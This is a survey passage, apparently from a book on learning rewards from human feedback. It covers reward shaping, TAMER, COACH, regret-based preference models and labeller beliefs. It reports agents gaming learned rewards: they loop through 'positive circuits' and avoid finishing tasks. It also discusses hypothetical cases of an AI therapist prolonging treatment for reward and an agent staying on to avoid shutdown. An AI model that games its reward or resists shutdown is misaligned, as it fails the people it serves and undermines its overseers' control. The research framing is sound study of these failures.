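The proof sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. If an episode never ends and γ is below 1, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. In both cases the extra reward totals −Φ(s₀). That total depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and keeps their order the same.

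In the example, the potential can be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, a step closer then gives +1 and a step back gives −1, which is the repair described above. With γ = 0.99, the step from distance 5 to distance 4 gives 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and the step back gives −0.95. The potential must also be zero when the time limit ends an episode. Without discounting, the looping agent then receives 5 in total instead of 0, so the straight walk leads by 10, which is the goal's reward without shaping.

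Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. Shaping of this form is therefore the only kind that is sure to preserve the best policy when the designer does not know the environment in advance.

We have no reason to expect human feedback to take this form. A person would have to take back the reward they gave for an advance every time the agent retreated. A reward model like the one in the Atari experiments also has difficulty expressing this form, because it scores the current situation, while the formula rewards the change from one situation to the next. If Φ is the labellers' sense of progress, such a model may end up giving Φ itself as the reward at every step, and the agent can collect it indefinitely by standing still somewhere promising.

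### Positive circuits

Loops of this kind occur with real trainers. Knox and Stone called them positive circuits in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and extended the work with further user studies in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). Both papers build on TAMER, the method that Deep TAMER later adapted to screen images. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for reward (+1) or another for punishment (−1). As in Deep TAMER, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback and ignores later rewards (a discount factor of 0).

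Other systems that learned from human reward also discounted future reward heavily, mostly with factors between 0.7 and 0.9. The one apparent exception used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its full value. With programmed rewards, researchers rarely use a factor below 0.9. Knox and Stone appear to have been the first to notice the pattern, and they traced it to the way people give reward.

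People tend to give more reward than punishment, even when the agent performs badly. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers did so during the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone checked 46 trainers from two of their earlier studies and found that 45 had given more reward than punishment and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of these trainers had been training agents that could not clear ten lines in a game of *Tetris*.

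If most feedback is positive, some loop of actions is likely to have a positive total. Without discounting, an agent that can repeat the loop forever expects unlimited reward from it, which exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal. Discounting makes the loop's value finite, but that value may still exceed the reward for reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth about 50. Reaching the goal ends the episode and prevents the agent from collecting more reward, so the agent has good reason to avoid it.

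Knox and Stone first tested this with reward models from 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on mountain car, the task of driving an underpowered car up a hill. They fixed each model and trained new agents on it with discount factors from 0 to 1, for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps. With no discounting (a factor of 1), the car never reached the top under any of the 19 models. At 0.99, it never reached the top under 18 of them. Yet under every model, agents earned more predicted human reward per episode with no discounting than with a discount factor of 0, even though they did worse at the task. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models, and each was going round in a circuit. Many agents had done well early in training, before they found the circuit.

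These trainers had taught agents that looked only at immediate reward, and they might have given different feedback to agents that planned ahead. The next experiment therefore used the same discount factor for teaching and testing. Trainers recruited online taught a simulated robot to cross a maze of 30 cells, whose shortest route took 19 moves. The agent, VI-TAMER, learned a model of the trainer's feedback in the same way as TAMER but recalculated the long-run value of every cell about 40 times per move. Its policy was therefore close to the best possible for the trainer's feedback, so Knox and Stone could attribute failures to the objective rather than slow learning.

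Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The number of agents that reached the goal five times differed by a statistically significant amount between discount factors of 0 and 0.9, and the difference between 0 and 1 was much clearer. Knox and Stone found at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 reward models. Trainers tried to adapt, and at discount factors of 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment than reward. One trainer at 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. But half of the trainers who mostly punished still created a positive circuit somewhere in the maze.

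### Hiding the end of the task

To remedy this, Knox and Stone hid the end of the episode from the agent. Reaching the goal put the robot back at the start, and its later rewards still counted. In the five-step example, an agent could then reach the goal 20 times in 100 steps and earn a total reward of 300, compared with 50 for stepping back and forth. The general positivity of human feedback also stops mattering once the agent cannot end the episode.

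With this change, the maze agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time an agent had learned successfully from live human reward while giving real weight to the distant future.

Looking further ahead also changed what the agents learned. Knox and Stone tested agents that had reached the goal five times by blocking their usual route two cells before the goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, 9 of 19 agents found another way there. At 0.9, 1 of 14 did, and below that none did. When started from each of ten cells off the usual route, 18 of the 19 agents at 0.99 reached the goal every time. An agent with a low discount factor avoids positive circuits, but it tends to learn the trainer's route rather than the goal. Agents with different discount factors may also have explored these cells to different extents, so part of the difference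 could come from experience rather than from what they valued.

The remedy worked less well for an agent that could not recalculate the value of every cell. No agent can do so in larger tasks, so Knox and Stone tried a version that planned only along paths from its current position. In the maze with the hidden ending, this agent first reached the goal after a median of 250 steps, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. Every cell started with a value of zero. Once the agent received positive feedback, it valued the cells around it more than cells it had not yet considered. It therefore stayed nearby, and the trainer had no chance to reward the last steps to the goal. The reward pits in the Atari games may have formed in a similar way.

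A final study added a pit that returned the robot to the start. In the plain maze, a trainer could prevent positive circuits by giving only punishment, which makes the agent seek any ending. With the pit, this would teach the agent to jump in, because the pit was closer than the goal. VI-TAMER with the hidden ending again did best. But a better optimiser can do worse at the task if the reward is wrong. When the agents could see that episodes ended, a larger share of the weaker planners than of the VI-TAMER agents reached the goal at least ten times, probably because the weaker planners were less likely to find a positive circuit.

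Knox and Stone recommended that agents learning from human reward either consider only immediate reward or experience the task as never-ending. For practical use at the time, they favoured immediate reward.

### Means learned as ends

Hiding the end helps when the agent can soon reach the goal again. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies tasks in which it cannot. The paper begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. Her choice looks the same whether she likes the taste of vegetables or eats them only for her health. If she likes the taste, vegetables are an end for her. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, they are only a means, and the assistant would help her more by finding a healthier ice cream.

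In reinforcement learning, this is the difference between reward and value. The reward of a state, r, is what it is worth in itself. Its value, V, is the reward that the agent can expect from there on, compared with the long-run average, if it acts as well as possible. A good stepping stone has a low reward and a high value. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward r̂ conflates the two if, after shifting and rescaling, it is a blend of them:

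$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1 - \beta)\,r + \beta V$$

Here c is a positive number, k is any constant and β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the learned reward is the value.

Their example has three states. The agent waits in a common state, where the reward is 0. At each step, it has a small probability ε of getting an opportunity to move on, and it then enters the instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state.

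Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1 in 100. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. The worst outcome is staying in the instrumental state permanently, at −1 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 for the instrumental state, a twentieth of what it gives for the goal. Staying there earns 5 per step, while a full round earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step. The agent therefore stays in the instrumental state and gets the worst possible true reward. The same would happen with any learned reward above about 1 for that state.

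In this example, the goal is only one step from the instrumental state, so the instrumental state's value is about 97 higher than the common state's, almost the same as the goal's 99. A blend with β just over 0.02 is therefore enough to trap the agent. By the general theorem, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, the best policy under the learned reward is the worst policy under the true one, provided M is large enough and ε small enough.

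The harm occurs only when highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and a state with high value but low reward is easy to stay in or return to. Without the long wait in the common state, the agent would do better by going to the goal than by standing next to it.

### How comparisons turn value into reward

Marklund and colleagues then ask whether ordinary preference learning produces such a blend. Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards it contains. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also consider where the clip leaves the agent, so that they judge a clip ending in state s_T by

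$$r(s_0) + r(s_1) + \dots + r(s_{T-1}) + V(s_T)$$

When a person compares two single moves from the same starting point, the starting reward is the same for both, so the choice depends only on the values of the states where the moves end. The standard method attributes the choice to reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of this kind linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent then gets stuck whenever the reward at the goal is more than about 1.01.

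Longer clips contain more of the actual reward, so the method learns a mixture. The proof doesn't cover real Atari labels, because the clips last 25 steps and usually start in different places. The definition of conflation is also strict. Marklund and colleagues accept that rewards learned in practice will rarely be an exact mixture, but they still expect anticipation to influence those rewards strongly.

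The result also shows that how value enters the reward matters. In Ng, Harada and Russell's formula, a designer can safely use V as the potential, because the agent gains reward when it moves to a better state and loses reward when it moves to a worse one. If the designer uses V directly as the reward, the agent is rewarded again at every step it stays in the better state.

Marklund and colleagues ran no experiments. Their main example from practice is a video by Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* climbs a ladder and stays at the top. The learned reward is high as the agent climbs, although the key it needs is further on. The video fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that human judgement caused the problem. The agent was trained on a frozen reward model from the best of several runs, and the human conditions had only one run each, so the labels almost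 certainly came from a program that compares scores and does not anticipate anything. The high reward on the ladder could instead have come from labelling whole clips, since a label covers all 25 steps and does not show which of them earned the points.

Environment rewards can go wrong in the same way if the designer rewards the means to a goal. Marklund and colleagues recall a 1998 simulation in which an agent riding a bicycle earned reward for getting closer to a destination. The agent learned to circle the destination at varying distances without ever arriving. In a boat race, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course kept circling through the same few targets and never completed a lap. In both cases the designer could find the mistake by reading the reward program. A reward model can reward the means without anyone having written that rule, and the mistake may be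 hard to find in the network's weights.

In one hypothetical example, an AI therapist treats patients who feel compelled to wash their hands or check locks. It learns its reward from choices between transcripts of professional therapy. Asking a patient to hold off for a minute is a standard early step, so the therapist may get reward for it. A cured patient stops coming, which ends the reward, so the therapist could get more by repeating the one-minute exercise forever than by moving on to longer ones. In another hypothetical example, people want to shut down an agent. If the agent gets reward for steps towards shutdown, it may stay on to keep taking them.

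### Separating the two

The 2026 paper identifies the problem but offers no method for solving it. A possible starting point is *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), which introduced the choice model that the 2026 paper uses. It shows that if people judge clips by the rewards in them plus the value of where the clips end, an agent can still work out their goals, whatever they believe about the future.

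The formula for judging clips suggests why this is possible. If two clips end in the same state, their expected futures cancel out, so the choice between them depends only on the rewards along the way. Suppose a labeller believes that a ladder leads to treasure. They will prefer clips that end at the ladder to clips that end elsewhere, but this may be because they like ladders or because they expect treasure. If both clips end at the ladder and one shows more time on it, a labeller who sees the ladder only as a means has no reason to prefer that one. A reward model that learns separate estimates of reward and value could use such comparisons to tell the two apart.

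Labellers would have to judge clips the way the formula assumes, and the data would have to include enough informative pairs. Marklund and colleagues doubt that perfect separation can be achieved. In their three-state example with the numbers above, the agent would stay stuck even if a method removed 97% of the value from the learned reward.

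## Feedback that depends on what the agent is doing and what the trainer expects

A program that computes environment reward gives the same number for the same event, whatever the agent did before. People's feedback on the same event varies with how well they think the agent usually performs, what they want their praise to achieve, and what they expect the agent to do next. A reward model whose only input is a clip of the agent's behaviour treats every judgement as if it depended only on what happened in that clip.

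### Praise that turns into punishment

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people rate the same behaviour differently as an agent improves. Online participants taught a virtual dog to walk to a goal on a grid as fast as possible without crossing the green cells. The instructions described the dog as already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. A bad dog walked straight across the green cells, an alright dog took a detour round them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every move, participants set a slider between −50 and 50, labelled from a mild electric shock to treats.

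The researchers had scripted all the dog's moves. In the first two episodes, the dog performed badly, alright or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the alright route, so all participants rated the same first step.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

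People who had watched the dog cross the green cells tended to reward the detour, while the others tended to punish it. Ratings varied widely within each group, but the difference between the "bad" group and each of the others was statistically significant. Earlier projects had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, perhaps simply because they get tired. Tiredness can't explain this result, because each group trained its dog for the same number of episodes and the feedback changed sign.

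A reward model trained on both kinds of rating for the same step can only average them. Comparisons between clips are probably less affected, because the labeller can judge one clip against the other.

### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback estimates an action's advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s, a) = Q^{\pi}(s, a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here Q is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy π, and V is the return it can expect if it follows π from s. The advantage is therefore how much better the action is than what the agent usually does in that state.

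Suppose three actions lead to returns of 2, 5 and 10. If the agent almost always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about 3 and deserves praise. Once the agent almost always takes the best one, the middle action's advantage is about −5. The best action's advantage falls from 8 to 0 as the agent adopts it, much as a trainer stops praising a dog for a trick it has mastered.

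An algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses this idea to change the policy directly, without a reward model. In a standard actor-critic algorithm, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. In COACH, a person replaces the critic. After each action, the policy's weights θ change by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, \frac{f}{\pi(s, a)} \, \nabla_\theta \pi(s, a)$$

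where f is the person's feedback and α sets the size of the change. The last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy alone. Dividing by the action's probability corrects for the extra feedback that an agent collects on the actions it tries most often.

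If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve. Trainers cannot see the policy, so they have to infer it from the agent's behaviour.

### Training a robot with COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer, one of the researchers, pressed buttons to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the software applied each signal to the robot's movement about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the movements before that.

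The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. Three were simple, such as following a ball. The other two built on earlier lessons. In one, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away when it got close, then did the same with a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot went back and forth between them. In the other, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, then gave a +4 for the whole sequence.

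TAMER, the method behind Knox and Stone's experiments, learned only the three simple behaviours and tended to forget earlier training when it learned something new. To show why, the researchers rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. With both in view, it stayed still as intended, but after one more reward for staying still, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its predicted reward for staying still below that for driving forward. COACH avoids this problem because any positive signal strengthens the rewarded action.

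The comparison is informal, since the only trainer knew how COACH worked and used strategies that suited it. But the forgetting follows from TAMER's assumption that feedback measures a fixed quantity, so it should also happen with other trainers who praise less over time.

### Do people pay the learner or inform it?

A trainer can use a biscuit as a reward, which the dog will work to get more of, or as information that the dog has done the right thing. If the dog is working for biscuits, the trainer must make sure it can't get more of them by taking a detour than by going home. A trainer who is only telling the dog what is right can give a biscuit for every correct step without this precaution.

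*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) introduced a task to find out which of these things people do. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) extended it to three sets of experiments. A virtual dog starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid. It should walk up two tiles and then right two to reach a house, staying out of the garden, which fills the four tiles at the bottom right.

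In the first experiment, 39 online participants rated 24 moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to treats (+1). The moves covered every possible step on the grid, so the researchers could calculate what any route would earn. One loop goes up twice, right once, down twice through the garden and left to the start. It earned an average of +1.20 because people tended to reward four of its moves and punish the other two.

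Of the 39 participants, 35 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. After accounting for each person's view of what dogs like, Ho and colleagues found that 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a reward-seeking dog would exploit.

Two patterns of feedback were common. Fifteen people, on average, rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, so the dog could collect praise by walking back and forth. Neither account predicted this pattern. These people may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the rest of the task.

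Trainers might withdraw the intermediate rewards once a dog knows the way. To test this, the researchers had new participants train a single dog whose improvement was scripted. After two perfect days, the same loop still earned an average of +0.67. After seven perfect days in another experiment, it earned +0.19, which was not statistically different from zero, but people were still rewarding the correct steps. Feedback that matched the advantage exactly would have stopped by then, so treating feedback as an advantage predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

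### What happens to a learner that maximises praise

In the last set of experiments, 540 people trained real learning algorithms over ten game days of at most ten steps each. Four of the six algorithms treated feedback as reward and maximised it. The other two treated it as evidence of the policy the trainer wanted. They started with a prior probability for every possible target policy π\* and updated it with each piece of feedback:

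$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

The last factor is the probability that a trainer who wanted π\* would have given feedback fᵢ to action aᵢ in state sᵢ. Rewarding an action raises the probability of policies that include it, and punishing it lowers that probability. Praise for following the path, however much the learner receives, gives it no incentive to go back and collect more.

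People taught all six algorithms to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as evidence learned to go on into the house consistently. The others often kept moving up and down the path collecting praise, which is the kind of positive circuit that Knox and Stone had found. Algorithms that planned ahead using a map of the grid did worse overall than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding these circuits.

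The task was not too hard for a reward maximiser, since scripted trainers who punished backward steps and gave a large reward for entering the house could teach it to all six algorithms. The human participants did not switch to this kind of feedback, even when the dog was visibly exploiting their rewards. In one experiment, they gave slightly more reward for intermediate steps to the algorithms that planned ahead. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child instead of a dog.

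Participants had little time to adapt and weren't told how the learner worked. But Knox and Stone's maze trainers did adapt and still often created circuits. People who receive punishment seem to read it as a message too. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something.

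### Summed reward or regret

People who compare clips may also be judging how well the agent acted, as well as what it gained. Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that they compare the summed reward in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible play. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip σ that runs from state s₀ to state s_T is

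$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left[r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1} + V^*(s_T)\right]$$

V\*(s) is the return from state s if the agent plays perfectly from there on. The term in brackets is the reward the agent received during the clip plus the most it could still receive afterwards. A clip of perfect play has a regret of 0, and every mistake increases it. The model predicts choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, with negative regret in place of summed reward.

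For example, an agent is five steps from a goal and receives a reward of -1 for each step. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away.

| | Clip A: towards the goal | Clip B: away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Best return from the start | −5 | −5 |
| Reward during the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best return from the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The summed reward is the same for both clips, so the standard model predicts that people choose each one half the time. The regret model predicts that they choose clip A 98% of the time.

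The two models can also favour opposite clips. In another example from the 2022 paper, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before it hits. The other shows a car that escapes a crash and only scrapes the wall. The standard model favours the first clip because the scrape reduces the reward in the second, while the first ends before the crash can reduce its reward.

Marklund and colleagues' formula for judging clips also counts the value of the position where a clip ends. Regret counts this too, but subtracts the value of the starting position, so a clip gets no credit for starting in a good one.

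When outcomes depend partly on chance, Knox and colleagues remove luck from the regret formula. Regret then equals minus the sum of the optimal advantages, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which compare each action with optimal behaviour instead of the agent's usual behaviour. Under this formula, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

### Evidence for the regret model

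Knox and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose between clips of a delivery agent moving over a grid of different road surfaces. The regret model predicted their choices better than the summed-reward model did, and rewards fitted with it also tended to produce better policies. In grid tasks where episodes could end early, the summed-reward model did extremely badly with both human and synthetic choices unless the team corrected for the missing zero point.

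The human data come from one task in which every move had a predictable result, so they cannot show whether people ignore luck when giving feedback. The instructions people are given could also affect whether they do. Christiano and colleagues' instructions to their contractors focused on outcomes more than decisions.

Knox and colleagues also prove that an unlimited number of choices based on regret always identifies the best policies, while choices based on summed reward may not. In their example, a gamble has an equal chance of losing 10 or winning a prize, and a safe option gives 0. A person who always picks the clip with more reward ranks the win first, the safe option second and the loss last. This ranking is the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, although the gamble is worth taking at 11 and not at 9. A person who judges by regret prefers the safe option when the prize is 9 and the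 gamble when it is 11, even in a clip where the gamble loses.

The second person's choices are more informative because that person already knows whether the gamble is worth taking. The regret model assumes that labellers recognise good play when they see it. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less likely when labellers lack expertise. The model would probably have been a poor fit for the labellers who struggled to judge short clips of *Q\*bert*.

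### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret but the network is trained on the assumption that they judge by summed reward, it learns an estimate of the optimal advantage. The reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises this estimate as if it were reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this would be harmless if the estimate were exact. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and all other actions have negative advantages. The highest possible total is therefore 0, and the agent can reach it only by taking a best action every time, whatever the discount factor.

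The optimal advantage is also the reward that Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping formula gives when the potential is V\*. With this reward, the agent gets immediate feedback on whether an action was right, so it should learn faster. In 100 small tasks, a standard algorithm learned faster from an estimated advantage than from the true reward.

An agent that maximises the advantage also avoids the stepping-stone trap that Marklund and colleagues described, because staying put has a negative advantage whenever moving on would be better. Choices between single moves from the same starting point cannot separate value from advantage, so what the reward model learns depends on its input. A model that scores only the situation where the move ends learns value, while one that scores the action together with the situation before it can learn the advantage.

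Real estimates contain errors, and the zero point is again uncertain. If the best actions around some loop are estimated at slightly above 0, the loop becomes a positive circuit. If every loop has a negative total, an agent that does not discount future reward will try to end the task, even when it should keep going.

Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 small grid tasks with synthetic choices based on regret. They compared an agent that maximised the summed estimates with one that took the action with the highest estimate in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the most rewarding loop's total reward correctly predicted which agent would do better.

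Including labelled clips that continue past the end of an episode, with zero reward after it, moves the estimates for the best actions closer to 0, but not exactly to 0. Taking the action with the highest estimate avoids the problem, because adding a constant to every estimate does not change which is highest. According to the 2023 paper, chatbot training based on comparisons already works much like this, because it treats each reply as a complete task.

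### What labellers think the agent can do

Regret compares a clip with perfect play, but a labeller may not expect the agent to play perfectly. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a driver who sometimes swerves may fall off the cliff and die. A labeller who wrongly expects perfect driving will teach the car to take the short road.

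Their model replaces perfect play with π_belief, the policy that the labeller imagines the agent will follow after training. The score of a clip is the sum of its discounted advantages under that policy:

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t, a_t)$$

The probability of preferring A to B then depends on S(A) − S(B), as in the Bradley–Terry model. The ideal belief is the one whose labels lead to the best policy that training can produce from the available clips. If the agent's abilities are limited, the ideal belief may not be that it will play perfectly.

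Dandekar and colleagues also bound the cost of a wrong belief. Let δ be the error in the labeller's estimate of how well one action in one state will turn out, compared with the ideal belief. If J is the expected return of the trained policy, then

$$J_{\text{actual}} \ge J_{\text{ideal}} - \frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma}$$

The error can change the agent's choice only in that state, where the agent then loses at most δ per visit. The discounted number of visits cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent could lose up to 100 from an error of 1, but only if it spent all its time in that state. The proof covers single-step clips, labellers who never answer at random, and a policy that obeys every label.

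The team then simulated an agent on a grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff cells worth −200. The agent took a random action a fixed share of the time, and the synthetic labeller's assumption about that share could be wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

| Labeller assumes | Agent 0% random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
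| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns, the correct belief gave the best result. But for the two clumsiest agents it did only slightly better than a belief in perfect play, and at 30% the confidence intervals overlap. Underrating a capable agent worsened the result much more here than overrating a clumsy one.

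### Changing labellers' minds about a car

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs affect real labels. They recruited 259 people online and analysed answers from the 138 who remained after attention checks and balancing the groups. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

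People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe drive did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairings of one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash gave the more cautious answers 31 percentage points more often than the other person did. Neither group differed clearly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

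Written comments collected after the videos suggest that people who saw the crash thought less of the car's abilities. But watching a crash may also make people more cautious about driving in general, which would lead them to make the same choices whatever they believed about this car. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour as training goes on.

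### Lasting and temporary effects

If more feedback from the same people would eventually correct an effect, the effect merely slows learning. This is mostly true of standards that rise as the agent improves, because the trainer's goal stays the same. TAMER's robot needed reminders of old lessons and failed at one of the five behaviours because of forgetting, but an algorithm that treats the feedback as an advantage can use the changing standard to learn faster. Assuming that people judge by summed reward when they judge by regret may likewise only require more labels, provided that the learned advantage has the right zero point.

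If the zero point is wrong, the agent's values change and it comes to prefer finishing early or never finishing. Its values also change if it maximises praise that trainers meant as information. It then prefers another lap of the path to entering the house, and a better learning algorithm makes this more likely.

Labellers' beliefs about an agent's ability affect whether it learns to prefer a quick, risky route or a slow, safe one. More labels from people with the same beliefs would only reinforce that preference. If a car learned to be cautious from people who thought it drove badly, it would probably keep taking the slow route after its driving improved, until someone collected new labels.

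## Same task score, different behaviour

Human feedback can often change an agent's behaviour without lowering its task score, because many policies earn the same environment reward and feedback can pick out one of them. In other cases the score does fall, as when labellers teach a car to take a slower route. The published examples vary in how clearly they show behaviour changing while the score stays the same, since in several of them both changed.

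### Two routes around a rock

A robot has to drive to a goal on a grid. It loses 1 point per move and gains 20 for reaching the goal. Two routes take ten moves each. The near route runs beside a rock for four of those moves, while the wide route never comes within three cells of it. The robot scores 10 either way. The rewards also arrive at the same steps, so the two returns are equal at any discount factor.

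Let p be the probability that the robot takes the wide route. Its expected score is

$$J(p) = 10p + 10(1 - p) = 10$$

The score doesn't depend on p, so a robot that always takes the near route, one that always takes the wide route and one that tosses a coin to choose are all following an optimal policy. Training moves a policy in the direction that raises the return, so here it doesn't push the robot toward either route.

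A person who watches both trips will probably choose the one that keeps clear of the rock. Suppose people choose it often enough that the reward learned from their choices is 2 higher for the wide route than for the near one. A designer can multiply this learned reward by a weight λ and add it to the task score. The table sets the near route's learned reward at 0. Its last row adds a version of the wide route that takes two extra moves and has the same learned reward of 2.

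| Route | Task score | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, 10 moves | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wide, 10 moves | 10 | 10.2 | 14 |
| Wide, 12 moves | 8 | 8.2 | 12 |

When both routes take ten moves, any positive weight λ makes the robot choose the wide route, and it still scores 10. When the wide route takes twelve moves, the robot chooses it only if λ is above 1, and it then scores 8. On video, both robots would appear to be avoiding the rock, so a researcher has to compare the task scores to tell whether the feedback only broke a tie or led the robot to give up task reward.

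The tie also depends on perfect steering. If the robot had a 1% chance of slipping into the rock on each of the four moves beside it, and a crash deducted 50 points, the near route would score about 2 points less on average. The environment reward would then be enough to teach the robot to take the wide route.

Two agents can also get the same score because the score adds together different kinds of behaviour. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) scores a simulated racing car by giving 10 points for each new tile of track and taking off 1 for straying onto the grass or kerb. A car that covers 100 tiles without straying scores 1,000, and so does a car that covers 101 tiles and strays onto the grass ten times.

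### What settles a tie without human feedback

A trained agent still chooses a route at the fork, even if the reward gives it no reason to prefer one. Its choice depends partly on which route it finds first. If a robot trained with DQN finds the near route first, its estimate of the return from that route rises towards 10, while its estimate for the wide route may still be close to 0. It then keeps choosing the near route and rarely gets the experience it needs to learn that the two returns are equal.

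REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly, makes whatever the agent just did more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. Its updates cancel out when averaged over both routes. But each successful trip by one route makes that route more likely next time, so chance early in training can decide which route the agent ends up preferring.

Some algorithms are biased toward certain behaviours. Soft actor-critic, a common choice for simulated robots, adds a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably. In Skalse and colleagues' formula for such policies, a cell with two equally good moves is worth (log 2)/β more than a cell with only one, where a larger β means a smaller bonus. If the open ground offers several shortest paths and the strip beside the rock offers one, the robot will cross the open ground more often and look careful, even though nothing in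 its training concerned the rock.

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that the starting policy can matter a great deal. They trained a network to imitate 9,875 hours of human play in *Bleeding Edge*, an online combat game in which players begin on a small island and leave it by one of three launch pads. The network reached a pad in 56% of attempts and favoured the middle one, as people do. After further training on 300 selected recordings, 100 for each pad, it reached a pad in 89% of attempts and used all three about equally.

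The team then wanted the agent to use one particular pad. A program compared pairs of the agent's attempts. It ranked attempts that used the chosen pad above those that used another, attempts that used any pad above those that used none, and quick trips above slow ones. About 100 comparisons were enough to train a reward model that predicted more than 90% of the program's choices on new attempts. The agent then trained on the learned reward with REINFORCE for about a day of playing time.

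The agent learned to use the left pad consistently, but it succeeded only about 40% of the time when the target was the right pad. The cause was its starting policy. Players begin at one of four points, two of which are on the right-hand side, but only 1% of the agent's successful trips to the right pad had started on that side. So in half of all episodes, it almost never did what the reward model would have rewarded. The problem went away when the agent first imitated the 20% of its earlier attempts that the reward model rated highest.

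The experiment shows that about a hundred comparisons can select one of several behaviours that an agent already has, but that selecting a rare one is much harder. The labels were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't test how people judge.

### Which changes to a reward leave the best policies alone

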